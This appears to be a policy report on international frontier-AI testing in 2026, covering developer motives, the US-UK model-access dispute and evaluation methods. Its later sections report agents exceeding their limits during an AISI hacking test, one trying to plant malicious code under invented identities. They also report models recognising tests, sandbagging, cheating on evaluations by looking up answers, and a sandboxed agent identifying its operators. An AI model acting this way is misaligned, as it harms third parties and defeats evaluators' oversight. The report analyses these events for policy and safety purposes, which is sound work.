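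OpenAI also had a regulatory interest in working with a single government. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked for CAISI to become the federal government's primary institution for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out preemption (federal law overriding state law) in far more detail than the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. A strong CAISI would help OpenAI argue for one set of American rules in place of many. An international center would not help with this, because it could not override a California law.

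Finally, developers may have preferred agreements with single governments because two parties can change a memorandum more easily than ten governments can change a center's rules. This is also an inference, and the evidence for it is only modest. The one known renegotiation followed a change in the government's priorities, so flexibility may have helped the government more than the companies.

All these motives are plausible, but the agreements are weak evidence for any of them, because no government has offered developers a joint center to accept or refuse. In 2024 only Britain and the United States had institutes ready to test frontier models, and developers signed with both.

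### What did the companies ask for in 2026?

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The leading developers called again for international cooperation in June 2026. On 4 June Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quoted Anthropic's condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to take part, and called the proposal an extremely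 complex form of arms control.

Four days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the company had long wanted an international organization to coordinate the leading AI developers and lower the risk of catastrophe. It would make coordinated action possible, including a slowdown when needed. Altman and Pachocki did not mention testing or access to models, although the headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* suggests an inspector. An organization that coordinated a slowdown would need to check who was complying, but they did not explain whether it would do this itself or rely on national institutes.

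Anthropic was more specific about testing. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory tests of models above a certain threshold of computing power. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named four subjects:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could make the other three dangers arrive sooner

Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. A public agency could do the testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or the government could authorize private organizations to do it. He also proposed a coalition of democracies whose standards would be compatible and whose regulators would learn from one another. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This would allow a joint center that only reported its findings, but Amodei did not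 propose one. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, is written mainly for the American federal government and encourages other countries to adapt its recommendations.

Altman and Amodei made their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and common testing standards with a system for notifying others of serious incidents.

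Amodei's remaining proposal came closest to a joint center. It called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. At least in Xinhua's account, he left open whether states would do this through a shared facility, national institutes that used the same tests, or inspectors who visited developers' offices.

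Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) describes the most detailed alternative to a center. It asks for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and run joint testing exercises. They could then adopt mutual recognition wherever their requirements and methods were equivalent, without creating a new institution.

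Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027 that would let the American government halt the release of dangerous models. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Smith's suggestion that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in "a national lab" instead of a private company. Smith had a national institution in mind even for a change that would take the most powerful computers away from Microsoft.

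None of the three companies asked for a jointly funded testing center in these proposals. Altman and Pachocki want an international organization, but for a different purpose, while Amodei and Microsoft want countries to test in compatible ways.

### How far do the companies mean it?

A company risks little by calling for an international organization that the American president opposes. The day before Altman and Amodei spoke at the UN, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. Gizmodo also observed that both companies were expected to sell shares to the public that year, which raised concerns that duties to shareholders would come before safety.

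Critics also suspect commercial motives behind the calls for regulation. In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) argued that Microsoft's plan looked like an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. That criticism applies less easily to the testing requirement, since Microsoft would limit it to the "true frontier" and exempt open-weight models. But large companies can afford lawyers and testing staff more easily than a newcomer that reaches the frontier, and detailed standards can favor the companies that help write them.

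The companies have put most of their practical effort into national rules. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its policy proposals, and its testing proposal is for American legislation. OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September while asking Congress for a federal law. Lehane argued that the United States had to establish credible standards at home before it could lead abroad. Starting with national rules is reasonable because an international body would be so hard to create, but it leaves the work of creating one for later.

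The calls still have some value as evidence. By asking for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases, Anthropic and Microsoft have publicly accepted more control than any bilateral agreement gives a government. According to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that coordination among developers would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties. After that statement, Microsoft would find it awkward to argue that no outsider should see its models, though it could still object to a particular center's security.

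### Would repeated tests make a joint center attractive?

For each round of government testing, the developer's engineers have to set up access, explain how the model works and answer questions, and the developer may have to delay the launch. If this burden is e for each government and k governments require their own tests, the total burden is ke.

A joint center would cost e for one round of tests plus an extra amount p, for dealing with more members and accepting a higher risk of leaks. The developer would save money if

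p < (k − 1)e

With two governments, the developer would accept a center only if the extra cost was less than the cost of one more round of tests, and with six, the limit would rise to the cost of five more rounds. Clegg's complaint about jurisdictions and Amodei's remark that international coordination would be "less burdensome to industry" show that companies care about the cost of repeated tests.

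The argument is weaker while testing is voluntary, because a developer can avoid repeated tests without a center by declining to work with another government, which keeps k small. Mutual recognition could also save nearly as much as a center would. If ten governments accepted CAISI's findings, the developer would pay for one round of tests plus some paperwork, and the model would stay with a government the developer already deals with. The developer would choose recognition over a center unless the paperwork cost more than p.

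Mutual recognition, however, would require the other governments to trust findings from an American institute whose instructions include guarding against foreign regulation of American companies. If they insisted on their own tests instead, a neutral center could become the easiest way for a developer to satisfy them all.

### What would change if testing became mandatory?

A law requiring developers to submit models for testing would remove their veto but would not by itself move the tests to an international body. The American proposals would keep testing in the United States. The draft bill described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) would require frontier developers to obtain a form of third-party audit, and CAISI's director would license and oversee the "independent verification organizations" involved.

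Laws also tend to follow what companies already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state AI bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had passed. If federal testing law follows the same pattern, Congress will probably turn the existing arrangements with CAISI into legal duties. Developers would then have shaped those duties through their voluntary agreements.

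Several countries could also pool the work by licensing the same private organization to test a model once and send its report to each of them. Private classification societies inspect ships for many governments in a similar way. Developers would probably like this because they could choose among testers and avoid repeated tests. Unlike in a joint center, though, the governments would not share a budget or decide together what to test. The testers would also depend on fees from the companies they assessed, unless governments paid them. For now there are too few qualified organizations, and the Institute for Security and Technology judged that most of what such a regime would need "has yet to be built".

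Once several large markets required tests, developers would care less about keeping governments out and more about satisfying them all at once. They would still worry about theft, leaks and delay, so they would probably first ask governments to recognize each other's tests, and accept a joint center if governments could not agree to do that. A center with strict security, a fixed deadline for each test and a promise not to share technical details with competitors would address many of their objections.

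Developers' preferences are an obstacle to a joint center, but probably not a lasting one. The companies depend on the American government for contracts, export permissions and protection from spies, so they would have little reason to refuse if it asked them to share their models with a center it had helped design. In 2026 the Trump administration, not the developers, tried to keep new American models from AISI.

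## What did the 2026 dispute over British access to American models show?

For nearly six weeks in September and October 2026, AISI lacked pre-release access to at least one leading American model that it would normally have tested. During that time it emerged that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. No other foreign institute had a stronger position than AISI, so the dispute is a good test of how secure a foreign tester's access can be.

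### The block in June

An earlier interruption affected every foreign country. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Fable 5 and the less heavily safeguarded Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter containing the order (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

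The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the jailbreak narrow and the software flaws it exposed minor. AISI, along with the US government and private testers, had helped test those safeguards before the launch by attacking them, but the order made no exception for the institute.

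The European Union had even less time with the models. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) objected that export controls shut out allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

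Britain asked for an exemption from the Anthropic ban. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a Telegraph report in which an unnamed source gave the request "zero chance", while officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone. They lifted it on 30 June, after letting a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5.

### Who chose the first users?

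OpenAI received a request instead of an order. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, for CNN, reported that the White House wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a small number of government-approved partners. The report relied on one unnamed source, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the limited release in a memo to employees. He wrote that the company had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which quoted The Information.

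In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was choosing which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through programmes that gave selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the companies' partner lists now needed government approval.

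A White House official, also unnamed, denied this, saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*). The two accounts are closer than they seem, because a company can have the formal power to decide and still be reluctant to defy an administration that had taken a competitor's product off the market a month earlier.

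### The model that AISI did not get

AISI went on testing American models over the summer. In August the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle of Reuters that it had early access to almost every frontier model. The record for 2026 was roughly as follows:

| Model | Release | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos preview | April, to selected partners | Yes |
| Fable 5 | June, to the public | Yes, to test its safeguards |
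| Claude Opus 5 | July, to the public | Yes, to test its hacking ability |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected American organisations | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September, to the public | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September, to the public | Reportedly no |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which followed up an early September Financial Times report. It has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.1 but lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks, which makes it the kind of version that testers of dangerous capabilities most need.

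Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* took this as a sign that Anthropic might have made a one-off decision rather than adopted a policy.

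The restriction to American users doesn't fully explain the decision either. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that AISI had tested Mythos 5, even though that model had also been limited to selected American organisations.

Those tests had gone wrong, which suggests another possible motive. On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its systems during a cyber evaluation in which the models had internet access and some safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Ticong counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm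 outside the test.

Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. No report connects the pause with the decision on Mythos 5.1, and it may not have applied to AISI. But a developer could reasonably have wanted tighter controls before handing over a stronger model.

### The request and the reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

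The American official said the aim was to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked why, the official answered, "Because they're American companies", and called the practice a policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request is therefore fairly well attested, although every official who described it spoke anonymously. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

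It is harder to tell whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and nobody has published the date of the request. Anthropic said at launch that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access, which fits a request made before the launch. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed to the request so far.

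The claim of a consistent policy is also hard to check, because the White House had still not published its testing framework (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would fit the policy only if American agencies had finished testing it first.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The launches of 22 September made matters worse. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as also covering Claude Opus 5.5 and the two new GPT-6 models.

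On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeated the newspaper's explanation that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. AISI could again receive unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Later accounts also cite the Telegraph. The Straits Times reported that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions.

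Lobbying is one plausible reason for the change. The hold was also meant to last only until American agencies had tested each model, so they may have finished testing. The administration was also becoming stricter about safety by then. On 9 October its new AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents involving their models.

### Why did AISI's advantages not protect it?

AISI had advantages besides its experience and a close intelligence alliance. In 2024 it had signed and announced an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had also given it private tools and details of their safeguards, which AISI credited for the success of its tests.

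None of these arrangements gave AISI an enforceable right of access to a model. Its agreements with developers were voluntary. Its 2024 agreement was with an institute in the Commerce Department, while the request came from the White House. The intelligence alliance lets governments exchange their own secrets but doesn't oblige an American company to hand over a product.

The US government apparently didn't need to use a legal power either. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but Politico and Reuters both described a request. Anthropic had lost the use of its two newest models for 18 days in June, so it had good reason to comply with a request in September. (This is an inference about its motives, which the company has not discussed.)

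AISI's access therefore depended on the US government's consent as well as the developer's, and the government could withdraw it without breaking any known legal duty. A joint center that relied on voluntary agreements would be in the same position. A bigger budget or better testers would not help much, since AISI was already the best-funded institute of its kind.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI would need a new British law to have a legal right of access to the companies' models. Narayan said in August that the government would look at regulation if it seemed useful. But if Britain required an American developer to hand over a model and the United States forbade it, the developer would probably obey its home government and might delay the British launch.

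### Would a joint center be more exposed or less?

A jointly funded center would arguably be more exposed to losing access than a national institute. Officials who would not let Britain test a model alongside American agencies are unlikely to have let nine foreign members do so. The June order would have barred every employee of the center who was not American, even if the center had been in Washington. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less. In a center with ten members, an unrelated dispute like this involving any one of them could interfere with access.

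A center might also find it harder to regain access. If the Telegraph is right, one minister from a close ally persuaded the White House in a little over two weeks. The director of an international center could not offer Washington anything in trade or defence, and the member governments that could would first have to agree on what to offer.

On the other hand, a treaty could give a center the legal right that AISI lacked, by exempting it from export controls and requiring the United States to let it have each new model by a fixed date. If the United States refused, it would break a promise to every member and turn away a center that it had helped pay for and where its own experts worked.

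Such a treaty would make refusal harder but not impossible. States often reserve the right to set aside treaty duties for national security, the reason the Commerce Department gave in June. The treaty would also bind only the US government, so Congress might have to pass a law requiring the companies to cooperate.

A simple model combines the two arguments. Suppose a center has n foreign members. For each of them, Washington sees a security risk r in sharing a model and a diplomatic cost d in refusing to. Breaking the treaty would cost it a further T. Washington then gains by refusing if

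n(r − d) > T

If refusing access would do diplomatic damage greater than the risk of granting it, a government never gains by refusing, and a larger center is safer. If the risk is greater, each new member makes refusal more attractive, and only the treaty discourages it. In September the United States held models back from Britain alone, with no treaty, so officials apparently judged the risk to be greater than the damage even for a close ally. With nine such members, the treaty's deterrent effect would have to be nine times the difference between the risk and the damage. This calculation leaves out the possibility that nine governments protesting together would have more influence than nine protesting separately.

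Washington might not have to refuse if the center let American agencies get models first. That would satisfy the official's stated aim of securing US systems, and the June executive order already lets those agencies have a model for up to 30 days before other partners. But the center would need a guaranteed testing period of its own. If the agencies kept each model for the full 30 days, the center would have 15 days to test a model handed over 45 days before launch and no time to test one handed over 30 days before launch.

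The British case can't show how much a treaty would help, because AISI never had one. It also doesn't show whether a group of countries would do better than a single ally. The EU lost access in June despite its size, but that order applied to all foreigners, so it provides little evidence of how Washington would treat a group that included the United States.

The lesson of the dispute also depends on why the October reversal happened. If Narayan's lobbying caused it, close allies have an argument for keeping their own institutes and dealing with Washington directly. If the American agencies had just finished their tests, the same delay could recur with every new model, and a joint center would face it too.

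## Is the science of testing too immature for a joint center?

Even a center with guaranteed access to models would need tests that its members trusted. Testing frontier models is a young field, and governments may have been right to leave it to national teams until it matured. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A joint center has to issue results that all its members accept.
2. Members will accept the results only if they have agreed on the methods.
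3. Agreed methods do not exist yet.
4. A joint center would therefore be premature.

No government has publicly cited the immaturity of testing as its reason for not pooling tests, but few people in the field would call the science mature. In early 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for sound AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In November, Anthropic's engineers wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a claim about safety is only as sound as the test behind it and that good tests are hard to build.

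In 2023, however, British officials cited the immaturity of the science as a reason to found AISI. That immaturity is an argument against a joint center only if a joint center needs more agreement than a national institute does.

### The three joint exercises

The Network's joint testing exercises are the best evidence of how well governments can test together.

| Exercise | Led by | Subject | Models tested |
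|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | General knowledge, languages, accuracy | Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | More than one |
| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (hacking) | AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks | Two for each subject |

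The second exercise was meant to produce a shared way of testing models in many languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department lists every member of the ten-member Network except the United States as a participant. The United States is also missing from the list for the third exercise, though the testers used software that CAISI had written.

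The Network published the results of the third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in detail. For the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore's institute gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless jobs with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. To pass, an agent had to refuse the criminal tasks and do the harmless ones safely.

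The larger model passed 46 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99 per cent. Seah and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly because the models and topics differed, but they think the drop may indicate greater safety problems in agents.

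With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Agents also often failed harmless tasks because they lacked the skill to finish them, so a low pass rate does not always mean dangerous behaviour.

The nine teams divided the work instead of repeating it, so the exercise can't show how far they would have differed on the same test. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes graded the results in languages their staff knew. The grading gives some idea of how much disagreement to expect. Human graders sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two AI models also graded every run. The better one disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per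 cent. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans.

### Why does the same model get different scores?

For the hacking tests, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on two public sets of puzzles, allowing ten attempts at each puzzle. They then changed one setting at a time to see how much it mattered.

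The choice of puzzles mattered most. Model E solved about 68 per cent of the tasks in the easier set, Intercode, and about 10 per cent in the harder one, Cybench. Both sets measure hacking ability, so two governments that picked different sets could reach opposite conclusions about the same model even if neither made a mistake.

Most of the other choices had smaller effects:

| Choice | Effect in the hacking tests |
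|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | Success fell by up to 6 points on Intercode, but a fuller statistical analysis found no significant effect |
| Tools | Removing one lowered success slightly, since the agents found workarounds, but they used far more computing |
| Randomness of the model's replies | Model E's average score fell by 39 per cent between the lowest and highest settings; Model F's hardly changed |
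| Number of attempts | Results became steadier over the first five attempts, with little gain after that |
| Limit on computing | Doubling it made almost no difference |

Faults in the tests also lowered scores. One puzzle's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agent could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A team that missed these faults would have attributed the failures to the model.

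The rule for adding up the attempts can change a score more than any of these settings. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. Suppose it also solved A tasks every time. A strict team that counts only tasks solved on every attempt would report a score of A/79. A generous team that counts any task solved at least once would report (A + 45)/79. The difference is

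(A + 45)/79 − A/79 = 45/79 ≈ 57 per cent

The two teams would have the same model, tasks and records, but their scores would differ by 57 percentage points. By comparison, Model E's average success rate was only about 11 points higher than Model F's.

Each rule suits a different question. A company that wants a dependable assistant cares whether the model succeeds every time. A government worried about hackers cares whether it succeeds at all, since an attacker can try again. Testers call the generous measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is

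1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that such pass rates are the main statistic in AISI's tests before release, and notes that they don't show how a model reached its answer. Two models with the same score may differ in how often they misreport their progress or do damage during the task.

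The finding about computing limits went out of date within a year. Testers measure an agent's computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the July 2025 exercise, extra tokens stopped helping before the agents had used a million. By the summer of 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that newer models kept improving far beyond that. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8 per cent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks, and at least 30 million to complete its simulated 20-hour attack on a corporate network.

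AISI also measures hacking ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the best models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a joint center had adopted the exercise's limit of 2.5 million as its standard in 2025, its agreed method would have understated the best models' ability on this measure about sevenfold a year later.

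### What the Network has settled

The best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) completed in July 2026 addresses many of these problems. It advises evaluators to run several attempts at each question, check AI graders against human ones, keep full records and note whether a model's safeguards were on. It also advises them to divide their questions into three separate groups: a handful for exploration, most of the rest for finding the prompts and settings that work best, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Without this separation, they might tune the prompts to the questions they report on and get a score that is too high.

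For some of the most important choices, the document requires evaluators to explain what they did but doesn't prescribe a method. They should choose a rule that suits the test's purpose for combining attempts into a score, and state that rule. The strict and generous teams in the example could both comply and still publish scores 57 points apart, though readers could at least see why the scores differed.

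The guidance does not cover red-teaming, human uplift studies, how to build new tests or how to interpret results. Ten governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

Members have also published questions that they have not agreed how to answer. The AI Security Institute's February 2026 list includes whether every test should start from a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm, and how far all evaluators should use the same report template.

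After the Seoul meeting in July, the AI Security Institute announced that the members would next work on guidance for agents. The guidance is overdue, because much of the danger from current models arises when they carry out long tasks with tools.

Better science would not settle every disagreement. The Canadian institute observes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) that evaluators disclose different things because they have different positions and interests. Even if both fully trust a test, a developer protecting its product and a government protecting a secret will disagree about what to publish.

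It is partly true that governments lack agreed testing methods. They agree on how to run and report a simple automated test, but not on how to test agents and safeguards or on what a result means for a decision. A joint center would need agreement on these unsettled questions more than on simple tests.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. It might follow rules more carefully because it expects someone to check, or do something harmful because it thinks the situation is fictional. It might also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

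Some agents in the July 2025 exercise wrote that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other. One agent completed a fraudulent application and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Some of the tools were crude, which may have revealed to the agents that they were being tested.

AISI's own systems have also revealed more than intended. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described placing an open-source agent in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and a timeline of some of its research. In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Typical methods include looking up the answers online and finding a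 solution left in the test environment.

Cheating raises a model's test scores and sandbagging lowers them, but testers can't assume that the two errors cancel out. In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to report any case in which a model's output mentions being tested. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and how to measure this is still an open research problem.

This weakens confidence in everyone's results, including those of national institutes, so it is a poor argument for keeping tests national. A joint center would still need to vary its test environments and keep some of them private. If every model went through the same well-known environment, developers' training data would eventually contain descriptions of it, and models might learn to recognise it.

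### The incident at AISI

Testing can itself be dangerous, as AISI learned in July 2026 when agents acted against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided. It added that human alertness had prevented worse outcomes, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

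AISI had given agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what a capable attacker could do, which was common practice among evaluators. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its staff stopped the tests within about an hour of an alert from the institute's general security monitoring, but they had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

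Some of the agents' instructions were also faulty and implied that no permitted solution existed. That doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because agents also went beyond their task in other runs with correct instructions. AISI could not say for certain when the main agent understood that it was acting in the real world, so the agent may have been less careful because it thought it was being tested.

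AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it announced that it could resume most of its testing after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring, and reviewing how it designs tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI described the incident as one of several across the sector.

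### One secure site or several?

The incident is a good argument for concentrating the most dangerous tests. Live monitoring, isolated networks and specialist security staff are expensive, and AISI needed two months and the help of a national cyber agency to improve them. Most members of the Network have much smaller institutes. If ten of them ran such tests, the least secure site would probably have weaker protection than AISI had in July.

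Each institute that repeats a dangerous test takes the same risk again. Agents at AISI exceeded their limits in 10 of 122 runs. If ten institutes had each carried out the same 122 runs, that rate would have produced about 100 such runs. The real number could have been far higher or lower, since most of the actions that exceeded the limits at AISI came from one agent's sustained activity.

On the other hand, if all testing happens at one site, it stops when that site has to close. If AISI had been the only place in the world running the riskiest hacking tests, no government would have had new results from them for two months, during which Anthropic and OpenAI released several major models. A second site reduces that risk. If each site is closed for a sixth of the year at independent times, both are closed at once for a thirty-sixth of it, or about ten days.

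The sites would have to be independent, however. So many evaluators allowed internet access that a second site might have had the same weakness and closed at the same time. Sites with different designs would be safer.

Outsiders are also useful after an accident. AISI arranged for METR to review the incident, and by October AISI and Anthropic had separately analysed the model's behaviour, according to a follow-up by AISI (2026). If a joint center held all the expertise, it would have trouble finding qualified outsiders to investigate its own accidents.

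For tests of this kind, two or three very secure sites seem better than either one or ten, but that doesn't settle who should own them. Britain and the United States could each run one, or a joint center could have two sites in different countries. Governments can also share what they learn about safety without using the same facility. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber agency, has published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

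### The case for pooling now

The immaturity of the science can also be a reason to create a joint center. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and spreading them over ten institutes leaves most teams too small to do it well. In the July 2025 exercise, members contributed skills that no single institute had. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, native speakers checked translations, France tried another way of prompting the AI graders, and Britain supplied a statistical method for separating the effects of different settings. A center could keep such skills together all year instead of assembling a team for each exercise.

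Testing is also becoming more expensive. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Evaluators have to repeat such tasks many times, with several models, to get a reliable score. If the price of computing does not fall fast enough to make up for this, a full testing facility will cost more, and governments will save more by sharing one.

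The AI Security Institute (AISI) has responded partly by making it easier for others to work separately. Its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, shares parts of its testing software and explains how to use them. AISI suggests organisations can use the playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI". This spreads expertise without a joint budget, although software can't replace experienced testers or access to unreleased models.

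Competition between teams has its own value in a young field, because they can catch each other's errors. Suppose a team has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If two teams work independently, the chance that both miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent

But if half of each team's misses come from a flaw in a test that both use, the chance that both miss it rises to about 11 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that agreeing on methods has a cost. Identical tests make results easy to compare and leave the same blind spots everywhere. (Two teams will also raise more false alarms than one, if a warning from either is enough.)

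A joint center could keep this benefit by employing rival teams, as CERN does with ATLAS and CMS, two large experiments that look for many of the same particles with separate detectors and staff. Both announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, and physicists trusted the result more because the two had worked separately. The experiments share CERN's costly accelerator. Teams at a testing center would share computers, security and model access, and could choose their own tests.

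### Do members have to agree first?

Members could disagree about the center's results, as governments often do about reports from bodies they jointly fund. The argument for waiting assumes that all members must accept the results, but they only need to receive them. The center could publish a range instead of a single score, or add a dissenting opinion from one of its teams.

Mutual recognition, the main alternative to a joint center and the one Microsoft prefers, depends more on agreed methods than a center does, so immature science is a bigger problem for it. To accept an American test in place of its own, Japan has to believe that the American testers did what Japanese testers would have done. In a joint center, Japanese staff could take part in the test and see the records.

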